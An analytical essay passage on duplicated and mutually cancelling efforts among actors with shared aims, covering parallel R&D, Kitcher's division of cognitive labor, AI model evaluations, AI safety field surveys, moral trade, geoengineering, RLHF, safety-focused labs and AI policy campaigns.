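Donors can also hand the decision to an intermediary. In an experiment by Corazzini and Reggiani, this raised contributions and got more projects funded only when the intermediary had committed to spending the money on projects that benefited the group. Without that commitment, people gave less and coordinated worse than they did with no intermediary.

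### What a second attempt is worth

Suppose a project is worth V if it succeeds, and each team that tries it has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. One team gives an expected value of 0.5V. With two teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent, so the second team adds 0.25V, and a third adds 0.125V.

Whether the second team should join depends on what else it could do. If it has an even chance of completing a different project worth W that nobody has started, working on that project adds 0.5W. It should join the first team only if V is more than twice W, and a third team should join only if V is more than four times W.

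Duplication is easier to justify when each team is unlikely to succeed. If each team succeeds with probability p, the second adds p(1 − p)V, or 1 − p times what the first adds. A second team is worth a twentieth as much as the first on a job that a competent team completes 95 per cent of the time, and nine-tenths as much on a job that succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

Research on weapons development led to similar conclusions. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to run parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts Nelson's later example of a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which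 needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the last row, in which the Air Force builds another prototype only if the previous one disappoints. This method is the cheapest but the slowest. The right choice depends on how much the Air Force loses by waiting. Scherer adds that working in sequence becomes more attractive if the Air Force learns something from each attempt that helps with the next.

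Because the atomic bomb was urgent, American officials initially supported five ways of producing the material for it and took four into production. In December 1941 they considered the centrifuge one of the two best methods, but it proved too difficult, and they cancelled its production plant less than a year later. If everyone had worked on centrifuges, the project would have had no other method to fall back on.

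### Why someone should try the less promising method

The centrifuge illustrates a problem that the philosopher Philip Kitcher studied in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and who agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than building models by guesswork. Being rational, they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure. The group would have done better if some of them had built models, even though each chemist chose the method more likely to work.

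In one version of his model, n people working on a method with prospects p have a probability p × (1 − e^(−kn)) of solving the problem. The constant k determines how quickly extra workers stop helping, and only one of the two methods can succeed. With N workers, the best number to assign to the first method is

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2)/2k.

Suppose there are twenty chemists, k is 0.2, and the prospects are 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. The formula gives 11.3 as the best number of chemists to use X-rays. If all twenty use X-rays, the probability that they find the structure is 49 per cent. If eleven use X-rays and nine build models, it rises to 70 per cent.

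Kitcher then replaces these chemists with selfish ones who only want a prize. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As the X-ray group grows, each member's chance shrinks, until someone would have a better chance by leaving to build models. With the same numbers, the selfish chemists settle at fourteen and six, and they find the structure 68 per cent of the time. Wanting the prize brings them close to the best division without anyone planning it.

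This doesn't always work. If a method needs several people before it produces results, nobody gains by being the first to switch, and even selfish chemists may stay with X-rays. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because they can move a whole group at once. He also mentions researchers who would pursue an idea they think inferior because the community needs someone to. An actor who cares about the common aim should be willing to do that, but she has to know how many others are already working on each method.

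Prizes can also attract too many people to the same problem. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that uncertainty justifies some duplication but that competing firms may go well beyond it. Suppose a solution is worth 100, an attempt costs 20, each attempt succeeds half the time, and the successful teams draw lots for the full 100. A second team raises the expected value by 25, more than its cost, but a third raises it by only 12.5. Four teams enter anyway, because each can expect to win 23.4 on average, more than the 20 it spends. The expected gain after costs falls from 35 with two teams to about 14 with four, so teams that shared an aim and knew of one another would stop at two.

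### Checking somebody else's work

A second team can also be useful after the first has succeeded, because the first result may be wrong. Suppose one AI model in ten has a flaw that would do 100 units of harm if the developer released the model without finding it. Each evaluator independently detects the flaw 80 per cent of the time. The first evaluation reduces the expected harm from 10 units to 2, the second from 2 to 0.4, and the third from 0.4 to 0.08. If an evaluation uses resources worth 1 unit of harm, the second is worth doing and the third is duplicated work.

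The answer depends on how large the harm would be. If it were 1,000 units, the third evaluation would prevent 3.2 units of expected harm and be well worth doing. The answer also depends on whether the evaluators are independent, since one who runs the same tests with the same software will probably miss the same flaw. Repeating a test exactly is a good way to find out whether somebody ran it incorrectly, but finding a flaw that the test can't detect requires a different test.

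### Duplication and neglect in AI safety

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Government AI institutes in several countries have also formed an international network, and some of its members have tested models together. These efforts overlap on purpose. A developer may miss weaknesses that its own tests were not designed to find, so a rival's different tests are more useful than repeating its own.

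Comparing two evaluators' lists of flaws would show how much they duplicate each other and how much they have both missed. Suppose each finds 20 flaws in the same model. If 16 are on both lists, the second evaluator found 80 per cent of what the first did, which suggests that it finds about 80 per cent of all flaws. The total would then be about 25, and the two have found 24. If only 4 are on both lists, the same reasoning gives about 100 flaws, with 64 still undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It gives too low a total if some flaws are much easier to find than others, which seems likely for AI models.

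*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, gives a rougher picture of the field. It sorts about 800 links into more than seventy research agendas. The agenda with the most listed outputs, attacking current models to see how they misbehave, has 57. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts, has 44. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge who is right, has 6. Mild optimisation, in which an AI settles for a good enough result instead of the best possible one, has 4.

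These numbers measure how much researchers publish on each agenda, not how much of that work is duplicated. Fifty-seven attacks might each expose a different weakness, or many might expose the same one. Two of the four papers on mild optimisation might repeat each other. A small number doesn't establish neglect either, because researchers may have good reasons to think an approach unpromising.

The review also has gaps that could make an agenda look emptier than it is. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, relied on public information, and admit that they mostly captured work that is easy to turn into a paper. One agenda it lists is the company AE Studio's search for good ideas that others have overlooked. A commenter who appears to speak for the company pointed out that the three outputs listed there had titles that seemed invented, although the links were correct.

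*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Its list of organisations adds up to about 120 staff at ten groups classed under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 100 at three groups that specialise in evaluations. The two groups classed under AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers, have only 11 staff.

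The staff list is weak evidence that control is neglected. The Arb review lists 22 outputs on control, twice the number of people the staff list counts as working on it, probably because the list puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 of the people it counts at Anthropic come under interpretability, whatever they work on. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with different staff numbers, and a commenter who works on technical safety in academia thinks it leaves out many people at universities.

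Neither survey measures how often two teams did the same study, and the Arb review doesn't collect funding figures, so it can't show whether donors are waiting for one another. To measure duplication directly, researchers could ask teams with similar projects when each learned about the other, and whether knowing earlier would have changed its plans. Counting similar papers would treat deliberate replications as waste and miss abandoned projects, because teams that discover halfway through that someone else has finished may publish nothing.

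The Arb review may reduce duplication, though it doesn't measure it. New researchers can use it to see what others are working on and avoid retrying ideas that have failed. But it could also increase duplication if newcomers take a long list of papers as a sign that an agenda is promising and decide to work on it too. Since the review comes out once a year, two teams that start the same project in the same month would not learn of each other from it in time.

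AI agents that do research could make both problems worse. If a laboratory asks ten copies of one model to choose the best project from a list, they may well all choose the same one. In Li and Hai's short tests, repeated runs of a single model usually made the same errors. Ten copies that all chose the same project would cover one project out of ten, while ten teams choosing at random would cover 6.5 on average.

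A laboratory can prevent this more easily among its own agents than a field of seventy organisations can among its researchers. It can assign each copy a different project, or have every copy check a shared log before it starts and record its work there. Copies at different companies would still have no information about one another's work unless the companies published their plans.

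## When efforts for the same cause cancel out

Groups that want the same outcome can undo each other's work when they take opposite sides of a decision. By contrast, a team that repeats another team's study at least leaves the first study intact.

Suppose a country requires AI developers to let outside evaluators test each new model for 60 days before release. Two charities want to prevent AI disasters. One wants the rule to require 90 days, because evaluators need time to find dangerous flaws. The other wants 30, because it fears that long delays will drive developers to countries with no such rule. Every $100,000 of campaigning moves the rule five days in the direction the campaigner wants. Each charity spends $600,000, so the rule stays at 60 days.

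If either charity stopped on its own, the other would move the rule by 30 days. If both stopped, the rule would be the same and they would have $1.2 million to spend on something they both value, such as training evaluators. When their budgets are unequal, the spending cancels only in part. If one charity spends $600,000 and the other $400,000, the rule moves ten days, as it would if the first had spent $200,000 unopposed. The remaining $800,000 of their combined spending has no effect on the rule.

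Unlike the unilateralist's curse, efforts that cancel out do harm even when the outcome is good. Even if sixty days is the best possible rule, the charities have wasted the money they spent opposing each other.

When a rule doesn't change, the two campaigns may have cancelled out, or legislators may have ignored both. A truce saves money in either case. But a charity considering stopping alone needs to know which happened, because it loses 30 days by ending a campaign that works and nothing by ending one that legislators ignore. It could look at the results in places where only one side campaigned.

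Because the charities share an aim, they could also pay for a study of whether testing rules drive developers abroad. If they both accepted its findings and still disagreed, they would know that their dispute was about priorities. One charity might, for example, care more about patients waiting for medicines that a delayed model could help discover.

### Trading instead of campaigning

Charities that cannot settle a dispute can still agree to stop spending money on it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two colleagues who each plan to donate $1,000, one to a campaign for a gun-control bill and the other to a campaign against it. Both also think well of Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty, and would rather it received $2,000 than have their donations cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead. This is *moral trade*, an exchange in which parties with different moral views or priorities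 each change what they do to get a result that both consider better.

The same exchange works even if the two charities disagree only about facts. Ord points out that much share trading happens only because people have different beliefs about future prices.

The exchange also works if each side somewhat overrates its own campaign. Suppose each charity believes its own dollars move the rule twice as far as its opponent's. Each then values continuing to campaign as much as $300,000 of unopposed campaigning. It should still agree to spend the joint $1.2 million on training evaluators if it thinks a dollar of training is worth more than a quarter as much as a dollar of unopposed campaigning.

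Each side must be able to check that the other keeps its promise. Ord suggests showing receipts, or depositing money that a party forfeits if it breaks the deal. Parties who expect to trade again also have a reason to be honest. A charity could publish its accounts, but it might still campaign through allies whose spending doesn't appear in them.

It is harder to know what the other side would have done without the deal. Suppose the charity that wants 90 days had secretly planned to spend only $200,000 on its campaign and the other $400,000 on training evaluators. Without a deal, its opponent's $600,000 would have brought the rule down to 40 days. Under the deal the rule stays at 60, so the opponent has given up a 20-day reduction in return for training that its rival would mostly have paid for anyway. Ord thinks contracts can do little to solve this problem, because even an honest party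 may not know what it would have done. He expects such trades to work best over short periods, such as a year, and between people who know each other to be sincere.

A website called Repledge tried to organise moral trades before the 2012 American presidential election. Supporters of the two main parties would pledge donations, and the site would match opposing dollars and send them to charities the donors had chosen. Only the surplus would go to the party with more pledged. The site closed before it made any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. Ord knows of nothing that would prevent a similar site for donations that are not election contributions. Donors could also set their own rate, for example agreeing to cancel each of their dollars against 80 cents from the other side.

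Groups with different priorities can also gain by working together, even if neither wants to work on the other's project. Suppose two groups each produce one unit of value alone but three units together, and each values the other's project at 30 per cent of its own. Working separately, each gets 1.3. If they work together on one group's project, that group gets 3 but the other gets only 0.9, so the other refuses. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 1.95. Ord suggests taking turns if the opportunity recurs, and a coin toss or a side payment if it does not.

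### When only one direction is open

Efforts can cancel out only if actors can push the outcome in either direction. When anyone can raise a level and nobody can lower it, whoever wants the highest level sets it for everyone. Weitzman (2015) calls that actor the *free driver* in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* and applies the idea to geoengineering, which a single country could afford.

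This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but nobody in Weitzman's model makes a mistake. A hot country wants more cooling than a cold one, and would still want more if everyone knew all the facts.

Suppose ten equally populous nations prefer 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of cooling. Weitzman gives too much cooling three times the weight of too little, so each nation loses 0.75 for every unit above its preferred level and 0.25 for every unit below. The tenth nation sets the level at 10, and the other nine lose 33.75 in total. With no cooling, all ten together would lose only 13.75. The best level is 3, with a total loss of 9.25.

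Weitzman proves that a vote can reach this level. Raising the amount of cooling would take the votes of at least three-quarters of the nations, and lowering it would take only a quarter. Eight of the ten nations would vote to go from 2 units to 3, which is enough. Only seven would vote to go from 3 to 4, and only two would vote to go back to 2, so the level stays at 3. The proof holds only if every nation weighs too much and too little cooling in the same way. He concedes that his proposal is almost surely naive, since there are few precedents for binding international votes.

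### When others can push back

Weitzman assumes that other nations would find it hard to reverse the cooling. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, ask what happens if they can reverse it, for example by releasing a warming gas. In their main model, two nations choose how much to cool or warm the planet. Each nation's losses grow with the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one it prefers, and its costs grow with the square of its own effort.

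Suppose nation A wants 4.5 units of cooling and nation B wants half a unit of warming. Half the gap between their preferences, Δ, is 2.5. With one of the settings that Heyen and colleagues use, A cools by 0.8 + 2Δ, or 5.8 units, and B warms by 2Δ − 0.8, or 4.2 units. The net cooling is 1.6 units for any Δ of at least 0.4, so a wider gap makes both nations spend more without changing the temperature. Below 0.4, both nations want to cool.

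The formulas give the following losses:

| Arrangement | Net cooling | A's loss | B's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cooling is possible, no agreement | 3.0 | 6.75 | 12.25 | 19.00 |
| Warming is also possible, no agreement | 1.6 | 25.23 | 13.23 | 38.46 |
| Agreed amount of cooling | 1.8 | 7.81 | 5.58 | 13.39 |
| Agreed moratorium | 0 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 20.50 |

If the nations don't cooperate, the ability to counteract A's cooling leaves even B slightly worse off, but it can also give A a reason to negotiate. A loses less by acting alone than by accepting the agreed amount of cooling when only cooling is possible, but prefers the agreement once B can warm the planet.

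The two nations may still sign the wrong agreement. B likes the moratorium best, and A would accept it to avoid a contest. Heyen and colleagues assume that if the nations disagree about which agreement to sign, they adopt the moratorium, because doing nothing is the obvious default. With these numbers, the moratorium is slightly worse for the two nations together than letting A decide alone.

People waste even more in practice. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020), groups of six teams set a shared level in a laboratory game with no mention of the climate. Two teams did best at a level of 2, two at 6 and two at 10. When teams could only raise the level, it averaged 9.8, and they earned 82 per cent of the highest possible total. When they could also lower it, it averaged 5.97, almost exactly the best level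 for the group, 6, but they earned only 34 per cent.

Teams lost 22 per cent of the best total to effort spent opposing each other. Most of the remaining loss came from large swings in the level, which was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds, at or below zero in about 23 per cent, and at 15 or more in about 16 per cent. A testing rule that averages 60 days over ten years may likewise have swung between 20 and 100, which would be much harder on developers and evaluators than a steady 60.

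### Interference without opposition

Actors who share a goal can also undermine each other's work. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes several ways in which actors can harm a goal that each of them is pursuing. The paper is mainly about AI systems, but some of its examples come from human institutions.

One is *accidental steering*, in which actors together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee. In one of his models, every contribution helps until the total passes a threshold, after which the whole total counts as harm. Suppose three charities each persuade a regulator to add a month of testing, and developers will accept two extra months but leave the country if there are three. Two campaigns are worth +2, and all three are worth −3. Each charity asked for something reasonable and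 could not have found the problem by checking its own plan. The charities need to know the total, so a shared list of demands would help them more than a trade.

Manheim also describes *coordination failure*, in which actors with compatible goals get in each other's way. For example, they may compete for a fixed resource that is divided in proportion to what each spends to get it. Suppose two safety charities recruit from the same small pool of evaluators. Each gets half the pool whether both spend $50,000 on recruitment or both spend $200,000, but at the higher amount they have $300,000 less in total for evaluations. He sees the same problem in science, where researchers spend time on grant applications that could have gone to research.

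Automated systems can do this quickly. Manheim recounts how two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Neither program was designed to harm the other. AI agents that work for different safety organisations could similarly outbid each other for computing time, unless someone sets a limit or tells them they are competing with an ally.

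### Whether safety research speeds up AI

People who want AI to be safe have long disagreed about whether some safety research makes the danger arrive sooner. The best-known case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. RLHF makes models more helpful and better behaved, which also makes them easier to sell.

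Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that later alignment methods, even very different ones, will need the same skills, and that safety researchers who avoided everything useful would do almost no engineering. But he doesn't think all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

A critic in the comments below the essay argues that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. The critic estimates that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replies that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He cites comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without,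 which showed a real but modest difference.

Those comparisons are good evidence about quality but weaker evidence about the race, because even a modest improvement could matter a great deal if it made a chatbot just good enough for the public. The size of the effect depends on how soon someone else would have released an equally popular product. If a rival would have done so six months later, RLHF brought the investment forward by six months but did not create it. The same reasoning reduces the credit for safety, because Christiano also expects that others would have developed RLHF.

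No one has shown that the benefits and harms of RLHF cancelled out. That would require estimating how much earlier dangerous systems will arrive because of RLHF, and how much better prepared people will be when they do. The two sides disagree about both, and could still disagree even if neither had anything to gain. Researchers at AI companies do have something to gain from safety methods that improve the product, which is a reason to seek estimates from outsiders too.

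*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* raises a different objection, about methods that slow developers down. Without regulation, only careful laboratories adopt such methods, so reckless ones are more likely to take the lead. Safety research could then raise the risk even if every method worked. The argument assumes this uneven adoption, which is less likely when a method makes models more useful, because reckless laboratories then want it too. *The case for a negative alignment tax* favours such methods partly for this reason, but warns against pushing ahead with capabilities while few reliable methods of this kind exist.

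These arguments suggest that a safety method that reduces performance may hold back only careful developers, while one that improves performance may speed up all developers. A law that requires all developers to use the first kind of method solves the first problem, so technical researchers have a reason to support campaigners for regulation.

Some people go further and want to speed up the abilities that would help AI do alignment research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that this should not be a priority now, because more capable models will probably acquire those abilities anyway, and a lack of trust in the models is more likely to stall high-stakes research than a lack of ability. If that is right, the extra effort mostly makes the abilities arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them.

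People also disagree about whether safety research would stall if AI stopped improving. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* rated safety papers by how much they depended on advances in capabilities. The share that depended on the most advanced models was 6.5 per cent in 2023 and 1.9 per cent in 2025. Among the quarter of papers most cited for their age, it was 7.3 per cent. Most current safety research could therefore probably continue during a slowdown, though more capable models often made safety methods work better and dangerous behaviour easier to study. The survey cannot settle whether RLHF sped up capabilities, because it measures only how much safety work depends on them.

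### New laboratories founded for safety

OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly because its founders feared what would happen if one company controlled advanced AI. In 2021 several of its employees left to start Anthropic, which they wanted to be even more careful. Supporters of such laboratories argue that dangerous AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders, where they can study the strongest models and show rivals and governments what good practice looks like. Critics answer that each new laboratory attracts money and talent, and gives the others another competitor to beat.

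The formula for the unilateralist's curse gives one way to compare the two effects. Suppose each of five laboratories independently has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous model. The chance that at least one does so is 22.6 per cent. A sixth laboratory with the same error rate raises it to 26.5 per cent. If the newcomer's example brings all six down to 4 per cent each, the chance falls to 21.7 per cent. The newcomer reduces the overall risk only if the common error rate drops below about 4.2 per cent. The rate must drop further if the newcomer also speeds up the race.

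Anthropic's history offers evidence for both sides. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Waiting probably lost it customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Anthropic released Claude the following March, so Anthropic's caution delayed its own product without stopping the race. Amodei's account of the company's influence on its rivals is also mixed.

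Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful, or made it faster. Dated records of rivals' decisions would be better evidence, because they could show whether a company adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had one, or brought a release forward because Anthropic was about to launch a model. If a company mostly adopted safeguards, the founders' influence helped, but if it also brought releases forward, their efforts to make AI safer may have partly cancelled out within a single company.

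Disagreement about means explains some of this dispute, because people with no stake in any laboratory take both sides. But founders, employees and investors become rich if their laboratory succeeds, and they may come to believe that its success is good for the world. Critics who campaign against the laboratories also have reputations to protect, though they usually have much less money at stake.

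### Insiders and pause campaigners

Among people who worry about AI, some work inside the companies or negotiate modest rules with governments, while others protest outside the companies' offices and call for a halt to AI development. Insiders say that they can test models, persuade colleagues and win improvements now, and that talk of shutting down the industry makes all safety concerns look extreme. Campaigners reply that insiders make the companies look responsible and depend on them for their pay, and that politicians will not do anything difficult until the public demands it.

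The gap between the two groups has narrowed since the employees' letter of July 2026, which asked for the means to slow development. They still push in opposite directions when a company wants praise for a new safeguard or a legislator has to choose between a weak bill and none.

Experiments on other movements show that radicals can help moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property, but radical demands did not increase support. The contrast with radical tactics made the moderates look less radical, although their description had not changed.

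A study of real protests had a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This was a correlation, so other factors may explain part of the link.

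But radical tactics can reduce support for the group that uses them. In other experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its members blocked traffic or vandalised property. So a radical group may lose supporters but gain some for its moderate allies. Whether the movement gains overall depends on which effect is larger.

These results apply only loosely to AI. A campaigner who marches peacefully for a pause in AI development makes a radical demand without using radical tactics, so the experiments give little reason to expect either a benefit or a backlash. The experiments also measured what people said about groups, not what legislators did. People already had strong opinions about animals and the climate, whereas views on AI may be easier to change. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* warns that hostile or premature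 campaigns in a young field could provoke a lasting reaction against the whole cause.

A direct test would be to survey the same people before and after an AI protest and ask whether they support a moderate bill. If support fell among those who had heard about the protest and held steady among the rest, that would suggest that the protesters had undone some of the moderates' work. If support rose among those who had heard about it, the two groups would be helping each other despite their disagreements.

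Money and status also divide them. An employee with shares in an AI company would lose a lot from a pause, and an organisation that raises money by attacking AI companies might lose donors if it praised one. But the employees who signed the July letter asked for something that could cost them money, which suggests that they disagree with campaigners at least partly about methods.

### Laws and campaign money

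California's Senate Bill 1047 divided people who said they wanted safe AI. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes, and could give the public a false sense of security.

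After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The campaigns for and against SB 1047 only partly cancelled each other out, because California ended up with a law between what the two sides had wanted. That law might have been weaker if nobody had fought for the first bill.

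State laws can create something like a free-driver problem. A developer that sells across the country may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so one large state can in effect decide for all fifty. People who want *federal pre-emption*, a national law that overrides state laws, make roughly this complaint. Their opponents answer that if Congress overrides the states without passing rules of its own, the most permissive policy applies instead.

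In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state that passes an AI law may now have to pay to defend it, and companies don't know which rules will last. Both sides bear these burdens whatever the courts decide, as the teams did in the laboratory game when the level kept swinging.

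Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it sees as a patchwork of state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised campaign funds. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If these were the only sums involved and a dollar had the same effect on either side, Anthropic's $20 million would cancel out $20 million of Leading the Future's money and leave more than $80 million unopposed.

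Much of this is a conflict of interest rather than people with a shared aim working against each other. Investors in AI companies stand to lose from rules that raise costs or delay products, and Anthropic might gain from rules that its rivals find harder to follow. But some of the donors may share an aim and disagree about how to reach it. Brockman, for example, later helped write OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, so he may object to state laws more than to regulation itself. One way to test this is to offer each side a national law with strong safeguards that overrides state laws. Someone who wanted uniform rules, rather than no rules, should accept it instead of looking for another objection.

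The total spent by each group doesn't show how much of the spending cancelled out. If one group spends money to support a candidate and the other spends money to oppose the same candidate, their spending probably cancels to some extent. If each group helps elect its own candidate in a different district, the money works in both places, but the two winners may then block each other's bills in Congress. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar contests in which both groups, one group or neither spent money, and then track how the winners voted.

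A truce would suit donors who care about safety and disagree only about whether states or Congress should act. Each side could withdraw the same amount and spend it on independent evaluators, who would be needed whether the law is state or federal. Each would have to check that the other side's allies did not replace the withdrawn money. Because the money is for elections, the donors would also face the legal questions that Repledge left unresolved.
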